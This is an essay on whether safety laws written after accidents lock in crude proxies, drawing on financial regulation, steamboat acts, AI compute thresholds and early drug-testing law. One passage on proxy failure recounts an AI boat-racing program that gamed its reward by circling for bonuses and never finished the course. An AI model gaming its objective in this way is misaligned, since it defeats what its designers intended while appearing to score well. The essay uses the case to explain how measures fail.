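# Do Safety Rules Written After Accidents Lock In Crude Measures? Lessons from Drugs, Chemicals and Software for AI

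## What is the claim, and why do rules rely on proxies at all?

Governments write many of their safety laws after something has gone wrong. A medicine poisons the people who take it, or a chemical plant explodes, and within months or a few years the legislature passes a law to prevent a repeat. These laws often rely on a proxy, something measurable that a rule uses in place of the risk itself. An official can quickly check how many tonnes of a chemical are on a site, for example, or whether the manufacturer ran a particular test. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) also use proxies. The best known is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

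A familiar criticism of these laws has five steps. An accident creates pressure to act. The legislature acts fast. In its hurry, it chooses a proxy that is easy to measure but only loosely linked to the danger. The proxy then stays in the law after engineers have learned better, because changing it is difficult or somebody blocks the change, and this is called lock-in. Finally, the old proxy prevents or discourages the use of a safer method, because the law either forbids the method or gives firms no credit for adopting it. If the criticism is right, AI laws passed in alarm after an incident will tie safety work to the rough measures in use when they passed.

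*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article, comes close to this position. It disputes the common view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, cites Cass Sunstein's work on legislators who act out of fear, and argues that it is "the future that must be preserved from the threat of law". That charge is broad, and the claim's five steps can hold or fail separately. For example, a hasty law may contain a good proxy, or a legislature may replace a bad proxy within a year. A case supports the whole claim only if all five steps hold.

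### What a rule costs and what a standard costs

The usual alternative to a numerical limit is a general phrase such as "Drive safely." That phrase is a standard, a legal test that needs judgment in each case. "Drive no faster than 55 miles per hour" is a bright-line rule, which applies or not depending on a fact that anyone can check without judgment. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by their costs. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards. So a rule usually costs more to make, and a standard costs more to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can find out what it requires at little expense.

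Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of a law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. To write a list of banned substances, the government must first study which ones are hazardous and at what level. A law that simply bans "hazardous" releases leaves that work to court cases, and the parties may have to repeat it in each one. The better choice depends on how often the law will apply. Dry cleaners are numerous and small, and few could work out the effects of their solvents for themselves. Specifying disposal methods in advance is therefore worth the effort for their solvents, but it may not be for a substance that hardly anyone uses.

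In symbols, let *F* be the cost of writing the law, *a* the cost of applying it once, and *n* the number of times people apply it. A rule is cheaper when

*F*(rule) − *F*(standard) < *n* × [*a*(standard) − *a*(rule)].

If doing the studies for a rule costs $2 million more than writing a vague phrase, and the rule saves $20,000 each time it is applied, it pays for itself after 100 applications.

Rules can still be detailed. Kaplow points out that tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what was safe. Agencies and legislatures also revise detailed rules all the time, and he doubts that the law in rule-heavy fields such as tax and the environment changes slowly compared with the way courts apply the general duty of care. He gives no figures for that, and it is one of the questions the cases have to settle. In his framework, the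 mistake critics have in mind is that a legislature in a hurry wants a rule's low running costs but skips the study needed to make the rule a good one.

### Regulating the equipment, the result or the planning

Rules also differ in which part of a firm's work they regulate. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide that work into planning, acting and output. A design rule, which they call "technology-based", governs acting by requiring specific equipment or steps. A performance rule governs output, for example by capping workers' exposure to a chemical, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule governs planning by requiring the firm to study its own hazards, write procedures to control them and check that the procedures work. American food law took this approach in the 1990s, when regulators began requiring processors to find the points in production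 where contamination could be controlled and to set a limit for each one.

In their analysis, which type of rule fits depends on two conditions. If the government can measure the harmful output cheaply, a performance rule will work. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, a design rule will work, because one good solution suits them all. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for management-based rules. The weakness of these rules is that nobody can say exactly what good management is. A firm can also write a good plan and not follow it. For example, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans.

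Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI fails both conditions. Regulation generalises, so it needs a fairly stable class of things with problems that people understand. AI systems differ in construction and use, and they change quickly. Coglianese and Crum therefore oppose fixed bright-line rules as the main tool for AI and favour management-based ones. They make an exception for tools with a narrow job, such as an AI-assisted braking system, which can reasonably face the same test as any other brake.

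Management-based rules still need proxies, however, because someone has to decide which firms must do the planning. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a management-based process-safety rule in 1992, after the 1984 Bhopal disaster had killed more than 2,000 people, but the rule covers only sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. A proxy can therefore serve as a gate that determines who the law covers, or as the duty itself. A bad gate leaves out dangerous sites and includes harmless ones, but a bad duty shuts out better methods more directly because it makes firms do the wrong thing.

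### Why legislators reach for a number or a list

Rules rely on proxies partly because the people writing them lack knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can generally work out how to make its operations safe more easily than the government can, and that the firm has little reason to share what it knows. Legislators are in an even worse position in the weeks after an explosion, but they can find the size of a tank on a form.

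Distrust of the regulator is another reason, as American air-pollution law shows. Before 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had great discretion over hazardous air pollutants. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, report that in two decades it set standards for only seven substances. Congress then chose the pollutants itself. The statute, as printed on govinfo, the federal government's document site, lists each one with its registry number, and EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* puts the total at 189. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics*, the new programmes were meant to make EPA regulate more quickly than it had under the original act.

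This history fits the claim poorly. Congress wrote the list in response to delay, and dealt with sudden catastrophic releases in a separate part of the law. The fair comparison is with the discretionary system the list replaced, which had produced seven standards in twenty years, rather than with a well-run system of expert judgment, which was not available. EPA has also changed the list since then, adding some pollutants and removing others, according to the Congressional Research Service.

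### Four ways a proxy fails

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an undated article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". The idea comes from AI research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, expecting it to score them by racing well. Instead, the program scored more by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, and it never finished the course. In law, a rule's purpose corresponds to winning the race, its text to the points, and its effects in practice to the circling boat.

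A proxy can be overinclusive, catching conduct that the rule's purpose gives no reason to catch, and underinclusive, missing conduct that it should catch. The 55-mile-per-hour speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones. Some error of both kinds is tolerable, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts that a simple rule that people can follow and police can enforce is often worth having despite these errors.

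Goodhart's law is an older and narrower idea. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Goodhart's Law* (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo) credits to Strathern (1997). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law, all of which start with somebody selecting or acting on the measure. Safety law needs a slightly different division, because a legal proxy can also fail when nobody selects or acts on it.

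Some proxies are weak from the start. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but it defined an autonomous vehicle so loosely that the term covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another. Coglianese and Crum point out that banning race as a variable will not stop an AI model from discriminating if it can learn the same pattern from zip codes. Some weakness is unavoidable, though. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the true goal plus random noise, and show that selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. The useful question about an old law is therefore whether its drafters had a better proxy available.

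Other proxies start out sound but become less accurate over time. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that threshold. The government raised it to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996, and four more increases took it to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, about 436 times the original figure. By then engineers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on the speed of a single machine meant little. Yet the government kept the measure until 2006, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts nearly seven years in which the controls were badly misspecified. Officials found it easier to change the threshold than the unit of measurement. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative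 AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a similar problem in AI policy. Over the past decade policymakers designed their tools around predictive AI, but the training, outputs and supply chain of generative AI don't fit the assumptions behind those tools.

Firms may also adjust their products to stay outside the rule. After the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its leading chips to fall within the limits and sold the new versions there. The department closed that gap a year later, and the commerce secretary promised to control any further redesign "the very next day". *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is sceptical of this kind of repair for AI tests, because replacing each failed measure treats the failure as a local technical fault and leaves the pressure that caused it in place.

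The remaining failure, which has little to do with measurement, occurs when a rule makes one method compulsory and a better one appears, even though the required method still works as expected. Coglianese and Lazer note that such rules can remove a firm's incentive to look for new technology. A factory that has had to buy equipment to clean up its waste may rely on it and never redesign the process to use less of the toxic chemical. The investment also gives the factory's owner a reason to defend the rule, which is one plausible source of lock-in.

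*The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses legal cases to illustrate how proxies go wrong, but it does not establish how common these failures are, and it makes no in-depth comparison with rules outside emerging technology. It also traces none of its cases to an accident. If proxies fail this readily in laws that were not written in a panic, the accident may matter less than the critics suppose.

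### A thousand plants and one tank rule

In an invented example, a country has 1,000 chemical plants, of which 50 are dangerous, and nobody knows which. A full engineering inspection costs $20,000 and always correctly identifies whether a plant is dangerous. Reading the size of a plant's largest tank off a form costs $100. The legislature orders an inspection of every plant whose largest tank is above a certain size. Of the 120 plants above that size, 40 are dangerous.

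Ten years later there are still 50 dangerous plants, but they are not all the same ones. Twelve dangerous plants have swapped their big tank for several small ones and are just as dangerous as before. Ten others have replaced their dangerous chemical with a harmless one and kept the tank. Ten safe plants with small tanks have become dangerous by adopting a high-pressure process. Another 42 safe plants have grown and bought bigger tanks.

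| | When the rule is written | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Plants inspected | 120 | 150 |
| Dangerous plants found | 40 | 18 |
| Dangerous plants missed | 10 | 32 |
| Needless inspections | 80 | 132 |
| Safe plants left alone | 870 | 818 |
| Cost of forms and inspections | $2.5 million | $3.1 million |
| Cost of inspecting all 1,000 | $20 million | $20 million |

At the start, inspecting every plant would find ten more dangerous plants than the tank rule for an extra $17.5 million, or $1.75 million each. Ten years later, it would find 32 more for an extra $16.9 million, or about $528,000 each. If finding a dangerous plant is worth $1 million to the public, the legislature was right to adopt the tank rule and later legislatures are wrong to keep it, even though nobody made a drafting error. These figures favor judgment over the rule because they leave out inspectors' mistakes and owners'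 court challenges.

Even the decayed rule is useful, since 12% of the plants it selects are dangerous, compared with 5% of plants chosen at random. Counting all of a site's tanks together would catch the twelve plants that split theirs, and adding a question about pressure would catch the ten with the new process. The rule would then find the original 40 dangerous plants again for about $3.5 million, provided the changes don't add any safe plants. Revising the rule is far better value here than inspecting every plant, so much depends on whether anyone has the power and motive to revise it.

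So far the tank rule has wasted money and missed dangers, but it has not blocked a better method. It could do that if the law also ordered every plant above the line to build a blast wall. The ten plants that switched to a harmless chemical would still have to pay for the wall, so other owners would have less reason to switch.

### Five tests for the cases

The histories of drug, chemical, software and AI rules can be put to the same five questions.

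1. **Did an accident prompt the rule?** Hearings and official reasons usually show whether lawmakers were responding to a particular event. Sometimes a bill was already waiting and the accident only carried it through, which makes the accident a weaker explanation for what the bill contained.

2. **Was it written in haste?** The gap between accident and enactment is a start, but a law can pass in weeks and rest on ten years of drafting. The age of the text matters as much as the speed of the vote.

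3. **Was the proxy poor at the time, or did it become so?** Only what specialists knew on the day counts here. A proxy that was poor from the beginning points to bad drafting, which more time might have cured. One that decayed would have decayed however carefully its authors worked, and what it needed was revision.

4. **Did it block a better method that existed?** This takes a real alternative, one that somebody had used or shown to work, and a rule that forbade it or made it pointless. A rule that merely failed to catch a danger does not qualify, because firms remained free to do better.

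5. **How long did revision take, and what brought it about?** The clock starts when the better knowledge became available, which may be long after the law passed. The cause matters as well: a regulator that corrects a number on its own initiative is evidence against lock-in, and a correction that had to wait for a second disaster is evidence for it.

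## Are laws written soon after an accident worse than laws that wait?

Legislatures often ignore a danger for years and then pass a law about it within weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Officials, lobbyists and academics are always developing proposals, most of which are never adopted, and they keep them ready until a suitable problem comes along. An accident or a change in the national mood then opens what Kingdon called a "policy window", a short period in which legislators want a solution and will take one that already exists. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, calls the accidents that open these windows "focusing events". They are sudden and harmful, and the public learns of them as soon as officials do, so they are hard to keep quiet.

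Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a less orderly process in a 1999 article on "availability cascades". People judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example. A widely reported accident therefore makes the danger seem more likely, and the resulting alarm leads to more reports, which cause more alarm. Some people join in because they assume so many worried people must know something, and others because they don't want to seem indifferent to the victims. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, adds that an accident may cause more outrage in a safer society, because people there are less used to accidents.

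The two accounts predict different mistakes. If Kingdon is right, the text of a hurried law is often years old, and the main risk is that somebody wrote it to solve another problem. The American drug law of 1938, for example, passed after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people, but Congress had been considering a bill since 1933. A cascade is more likely to make legislators address the wrong danger, or spend too much on the right one.

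### The case against crisis laws

Scholars of financial law have argued about this for two decades. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is the best-known critic of laws passed in a crisis. *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (Romano, 2014) argues that Congress passes most significant financial laws during or just after a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong. In Romano's account, Congress adopts ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly, and American checks and balances then make the law very hard to repeal. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* calls this pattern an "Iron Law" and describes the result as a one-way ratchet.

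Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals and large bankruptcies. The act required companies to have independent audit committees, restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and required certification of internal controls, the checks that a company runs on its own accounts. Romano reports that advocates had been promoting these measures for some time and that little research supported them. *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) reviewed that research. Studies using various methods found that independent boards did not improve company performance, and none of the four studies of audit committees and performance found a link. In the later article, she adds that the reforms apparently did not affect how well financial firms withstood the crisis of 2007–2009.

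This is good evidence that Congress chose measures with little support, but weaker evidence that the measures failed. The scandals were about false accounts, and a company can have honest accounts and poor profits. Romano also writes that the research gave minimal support to the idea that the measures would reduce audit failures, which is more relevant to the scandals.

Her evidence for lock-in is how long Congress took to change three laws. It took decades to repeal the part of the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 that separated commercial from investment banking, despite substantial agreement that the law had problems. It took eleven years to make fairly small changes to the accounting and bribery provisions of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, and eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement that an auditor vouch for their internal controls.

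Romano is also critical of Congress leaving the details to regulators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 crash, required regulators to write 400 sets of final rules and carry out 87 studies. By the act's first anniversary they had missed 104 deadlines. Delegation could in principle make up for haste, since regulators can study what Congress did not, but Romano doubts that this was why Congress delegated. When an agency fills in the details, legislators can take credit if the law works and blame the agency if it doesn't.

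These delays and gaps come from laws passed in a crisis, and her argument doesn't compare them with laws passed in calm times, which may be just as poorly supported and just as slow to change. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes even her starting point. It traces financial laws to a wide range of events and finds that the coalitions behind them are so fragile that some break up during the debate.

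### Coffee's reply

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agrees that financial reform follows crashes, but thinks there is no calmer alternative. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) uses the economist Mancur Olson's theory of interest groups to argue that financial firms ordinarily get their way because they are well funded and act together, while investors are scattered and poorly organised. A crash makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise the public behind reform. Once the anger fades, the firms regain control, regulators enforce the new law half-heartedly, and the legislature starts to cut it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". If he is right, a reform that waits until all the facts are known will usually not pass.

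Coffee and Romano interpret some of the same events in opposite ways. Romano notes that Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the internal-controls requirement. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes the same requirement as "quickly cut back", because the board that oversees auditors relaxed it for smaller companies in 2006. He also points out that the statute only required auditors to report on the managers' own assessment of those controls. The expensive full audit came from a standard the oversight board wrote in 2004, two years after Congress voted. So at least part of the cost that critics blame on a hurried Congress came from a specialist body that had time to think.

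Romano and Coffee also disagree about Glass-Steagall. Romano saw it as a flawed law that Congress could not get rid of. Coffee saw it as a reform that held for half a century, until the Federal Reserve began loosening it in the 1980s, before its formal repeal in 1999. How long a law lasted cannot settle the disagreement without evidence that it kept out a better rule.

A fairer test is the proxy in Dodd-Frank that placed a bank under closer supervision once its assets reached $50 billion. Coffee thinks this threshold was probably too low. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, which he thought might be too high. The number chosen after the crash therefore lasted eight years, and the industry wanted the increase. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold but far above the old one. The Federal Reserve's review attributed the failure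 partly to the weaker rules and lighter supervision that followed the 2018 law.

This suggests that lock-in depends on who benefits from a rule. If a rule is a burden to a small, well-organised industry, the industry will work to change it. If it protects that industry, it may last much longer. Coffee notes that the South Sea Company supported the Bubble Act of 1720, which banned new joint-stock companies without a royal charter and so kept out its competitors. The ban lasted for about a century. (Coffee treats the act as a reaction to the company's crash, but Parliament passed it in June 1720, a few months earlier.)

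### Oil spills, reactors and crashes

Research beyond financial law gives neither side much support. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of how governments responded to offshore oil disasters, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses varied widely. Some governments tightened standards or required more disclosure, others reorganised their agencies, and some made cosmetic changes that covered up inaction.

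The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), lists exceptions in both directions. Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant change in regulation, and Congress created the Acid Rain Program of 1990 without a crisis. The editors chose cases in which some change had followed a crisis, so their book can show how governments respond, but not how often accidents lead to laws or whether those laws are worse than others.

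Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, reports that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because officials need time to work out the causes and then to write and apply the new policy. This casts doubt on the idea that the whole process is hasty. One factor he lists as separating significant change from cosmetic change is whether the government had already invested in a reform that opponents had blocked. Such a reform is an example of Kingdon's ready-made proposal.

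But a ready-made proposal does not always win. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, a chapter of the book, examines the American response to the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, which killed 11 workers and spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. One month after the spill began, the government broke up the Minerals Management Service, which leased out offshore sites, regulated the drilling and collected the revenue. People had debated reorganising the agency for years, but the existing proposals would have brought its work closer together to collect more of the money that oil companies owed. Carrigan found that the split made little difference to how the staff worked with one another.

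Public attention peaked around the time of the break-up and then faded quickly. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level. In March 2010, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those who put the environment first by 15 percentage points. Concern for the environment rose during the spill, but by March 2011 those who put growth first led by 18 points.

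Carrigan sees one advantage in a largely symbolic reform. It changes so little that it does not commit the government to a policy the public will no longer want a year later. This is an advantage only if the public's later view is wiser, and people may stop reading about oil spills without having learned anything about how likely the next one is.

### Three steamboat acts

American steamboats allow a closer comparison because Congress passed three safety acts for the same technology. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law-review note, draws lessons for AI from these acts.

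On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act 73 days later. The act required owners to get a certificate from an inspector appointed by the local federal judge. The inspector had to check that the hull was sound and the boilers were safe, and the boat had to carry "suitable" lifeboats. The act defined none of these terms, which made it a standard rather than a precise rule. The judges knew little about steam engines, and many people who understood them were disqualified because they had a financial interest in building boats. Inspectors applied very different ideas of safety.

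The second act followed the wreck of the *Henry Clay* on July 28, 1852. The boat had been racing a rival on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Lindsey infers that an inspector had approved the two lifeboats, because running without a licence was a manslaughter offence and the court acquitted the surviving officers.

Congress acted even faster this time, in 33 days, but the new law was much more precise. It listed the permitted boiler materials and required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds. It specified how many lifeboats, life preservers and fire extinguishers a boat had to carry. It also required pilots and engineers to hold licences for the first time.

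Congress could write precise rules that quickly because much of the work had already been done. It had fourteen years of experience with the vague 1838 act. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had also studied boiler explosions with federal money in the 1830s and proposed legislation, as John Burke recounts in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). That advice was already available in 1838, so ignorance only partly explains the first act's weakness.

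The 1852 act still relied on local officials for inspections and placed few limits on how crews used their boats. It did not ban racing, for example. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Probably more than 1,700 died. The boat was far over its capacity and had a badly repaired boiler, in breach of the law. Lindsey blames corruption and poor enforcement more than the act's text.

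Congress responded nearly six years later with the act of 1871. The act created a national Steamboat Inspection Service with the power to write safety rules. It also set uniform qualifications for inspectors, let them limit passenger numbers and updated the boiler specifications to reflect changes in the technology. In June 1904 the *General Slocum* burned in New York, killing about 1,000 people, a few weeks after a federal inspector had approved its decayed life preservers. Lindsey's claim that steamboat safety needed no massive reform after the 1871 act is therefore too generous.

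The steamboat acts fit only part of the claim. An accident preceded each one, and Congress passed the first two in a hurry. The weaknesses of the first lasted fourteen years and those of the second more than eighteen, in each case until after another disaster. But the fastest law was a clear improvement on the slower one before it, and the vague standard of 1838 did worse than the bright-line rules that replaced it. Owners also remained free to carry more lifeboats than the law required. The 1852 list of boiler materials could have kept builders from using a better metal, but Lindsey gives no example of this.

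Lindsey's clearest case of a law blocking a technology is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which was not a response to any single disaster. It required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited speeds to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns. Members of Parliament cited fatal accidents, but horse-carriage operators and railway companies had also lobbied for the law. One member argued that vehicles moving at ten miles per hour would obstruct London's traffic less than vehicles moving at two. Parliament had heavy steam engines of up to fourteen tons in mind, but the rules also covered the much lighter cars of the 1890s until a new act exempted them in 1896. Lindsey reports critics' claim that Britain lost its early lead in cars because of the law, but does not try to prove it.

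For AI, Lindsey recommends precise rules, a central agency with technical experts, and attention to how people use a system as well as how companies build it. Lindsey criticises SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for leaving too many details to an agency, and compares this to the act of 1838. The comparison is not quite fair, because in 1838 Congress left the details to scattered judges and inspectors with nobody to coordinate them. The 1871 act, which Lindsey treats as the model, also left many details open, but it assigned them to a national body with the authority to write rules.

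### Should AI laws come early or late?

People who write about AI law disagree on timing for much the same reasons as Romano and Coffee. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that legislators are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Once a statute is in force, companies build their business around it, and some then have a reason to keep it. The rules of one large market, such as California, can also become the rules for everyone. Dickinson and Frazier expect compute thresholds, for example, to cover many more models than legislators intended.

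Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most AI harms to the courts, which can apply existing law on negligence, defective products and defamation. If legislators insist on a statute, they want it to expire unless renewed, and to take effect only once the government can enforce it. *Law Proofing the Future*, which Dickinson wrote alone, is also pessimistic about repairing rules, because writing them has become so slow and legally risky for American agencies that they increasingly issue informal guidance instead.

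Courts do have the advantage that lawsuits bring out facts nobody could have predicted. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and if the harm is large enough, the company may not be able to pay for it. The 1838 experience with steamboats is also a reason to doubt that general words such as "safe" will be applied consistently. The parallel is imperfect, since a higher court can correct an inconsistent ruling, while steamboat inspectors had nobody above them to correct theirs.

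Anthropic, an AI company with a stake in the rules, took the opposite view in *The Case for Targeted Regulation* in October 2024. It urged governments to act within eighteen months, warning that delay could lead to badly designed, knee-jerk rules that slowed progress and still failed to prevent a catastrophe. This is how Kingdon's policy window looks to someone with a proposal. But Kingdon's theory better supports drafting a law early than passing it early, because a good bill can be kept ready until the window opens.

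According to Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, few AI policy proposals are ready for lawmakers to use. He was writing in July 2025, the day after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks nobody yet knows enough to write a comprehensive AI law, and uses the European Union's AI Act as an example. EU lawmakers first concentrated on finished AI products, then added rules for general-purpose models, including compute thresholds, when those models became important. Developers then began to improve results by having models do more computation while answering, which a threshold based on training does not capture. Leicht nevertheless opposed the moratorium, because governments might need to act quickly and could already pass modest measures such as reporting requirements.

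In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell question the demand for more evidence before regulating. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that wants proof of danger before it requires any disclosure may wait forever. Casper and his colleagues would start with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and report.

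Dickinson and Frazier respond that reports are useless if nobody in government can assess them, and that such paperwork tends to survive whether or not it helps. Their example is American environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although the Government Accountability Office found little information on the costs and benefits of the process. This is a serious objection to reporting rules without expert staff, but it also supports hiring such staff.

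### Acting now or waiting two years

Much of this dispute depends on a few quantities, as an invented example shows. Suppose a disaster involving a new technology would cause $10 billion of damage. Legislators can pass a poor rule today that would prevent 30% of disasters, or wait two years while researchers work out a good one that would prevent 80%. Complying with either rule would cost firms $100 million a year. Legislators who act today can still switch to the good rule after two years, but firms will then have to replace whatever they bought to comply with the poor one.

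Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster without any rule, and *R* the extra cost of switching, in billions of dollars. Over two years, the poor rule prevents an average of 2 × 0.3 × *p* disasters, which is worth 6*p* billion dollars. Compliance costs $0.2 billion over the same period. Acting now is therefore better when

6*p* > 0.2 + *R*.

The table gives the average gain or loss from acting now, compared with waiting.

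| Yearly chance of disaster | Switching costs nothing | Switching costs $200 million | Switching costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$80 million | −$280 million | −$1,080 million |
| 10% | +$400 million | +$200 million | −$600 million |
| 25% | +$1,300 million | +$1,100 million | +$300 million |

If the chance of disaster is 2% a year, waiting is better even if switching rules later is free, but at 25% a year, acting now is better even if switching costs $1 billion. People who agree on how good the poor rule is can still disagree about whether to pass it, because they differ on how likely a disaster is or how easy the rule will be to replace.

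The calculation so far assumes that the good rule always arrives on time, but in the steamboat cases the old law stayed in force for years. Each extra year under the poor rule allows the additional 50% of disasters that the good rule would have prevented, at a cost of 5*p* billion dollars. When the chance of disaster is 10%, the cost is $500 million a year, which wipes out the $400 million gain in the middle row within ten months. A higher chance of disaster increases the benefit of the poor rule, but it also increases the cost of delaying the good one. If passing the poor rule delays the good one by fifteen months or more, waiting is therefore better however likely a disaster is.

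Waiting carries the risk that Anthropic described. At 10% a year, there is a 19% chance of a disaster before the two years are up. If legislators then panicked and passed a law no better than the poor rule, and it kept the good rule out for five years, the loss would be $2.5 billion, or an average of $475 million given the 19% chance. Acting now would avoid all of that loss only if a law already in force prevented the panic, and the act of 1838 did not prevent the rush of 1852. If legislators panic after any disaster, the early rule helps only by reducing the chance of one from 19% to 13.5%, which is worth about $137 million.

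The example also assumes that two years of waiting will produce a good rule, but waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to learn. Robert Fulton's *Clermont* made its trip up the Hudson in 1807, and Congress waited another 31 years before passing a steamboat safety act that left "safe" undefined.

Legislators could pass only a reporting rule today to speed up the learning. Suppose it prevents no disasters and costs $20 million a year, but lets researchers finish the good rule six months early. With a 10% yearly chance of disaster, having the good rule six months earlier prevents an average of $400 million of damage. The gain is $320 million after subtracting $50 million for the earlier compliance and $30 million for eighteen months of reports. The poor rule does better only if replacing it on time would cost less than $80 million.

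## Did drug disasters leave behind tests that outlived their use?

Three disasters shaped American drug law. Contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed children in 1901, a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in many countries until late 1961. Congress passed a law within a year of each. Campaigners against animal testing blame these laws for much of it, so drugs are a good place to look for a crude test that outlasted the reasons for it.

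### A sick horse in St Louis

In 1901 the St Louis health department made its own diphtheria antitoxin by injecting horses with diphtheria toxin, waiting for them to form antibodies, and bottling the serum from their blood. A horse named Jim supplied more than 30 quarts, according to a history on the website of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now regulates American medicines. That autumn Jim developed tetanus a few days after a bleeding. Staff should have thrown away the serum from that bleeding, but they labelled it with the date of an earlier one and, when stocks ran out, distributed it without testing it on guinea pigs. Thirteen children who received the serum died.

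Doctors already knew about this danger. In April 1901, the British article *The Antitoxin Treatment of Diphtheria* argued that a central laboratory should check antitoxins for bacteria, because a batch containing tetanus bacilli had had disastrous results in Italy. In the same autumn as the St Louis deaths, eleven people in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations. Parents began to refuse treatment, and diphtheria deaths in Chicago rose by a third in November.

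*An Act To regulate the sale of viruses, serums, toxins* (U.S. Congress, 1902) required manufacturers to hold a licence, admit inspectors and print an expiry date on every package. It named no test and left the licensing rules to a board of three surgeons-general. A senator introduced the bill in April 1902, and the president signed it on July 1. Congress held no hearings and took no recorded votes. The large manufacturers wanted the law, partly because they feared that cities and states would take over production. Inspectors visited ten plants and at first rejected four, two of which then corrected their faults and passed.

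Officials created the test, which the FDA calls the general safety test. In *Revocation of General Safety Test Regulations That Are Duplicative of Requirements* (2014), the FDA traced it back to 1909 and found it in the first Code of Federal Regulations, published in 1938. Lei, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Removal of the innocuity test from The International Pharmacopoeia* that it was originally meant to check serums containing preservatives related to phenol, which is poisonous. Officials later extended it to other biologics, which are medicines made from living material.

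A technician injected some of the finished product into the abdomens of guinea pigs and mice and watched them for seven days. The batch passed if every animal survived, none reacted unexpectedly, and none weighed less at the end. According to *Revisions to the General Safety Requirements for Biological Products* (FDA, 1998), the test could detect bacterial toxins that remained after the manufacturer had filtered out or killed the bacteria, as well as excess preservative added by mistake. Guinea pigs are very sensitive to tetanus toxin, so the test would probably have caught Jim's serum.

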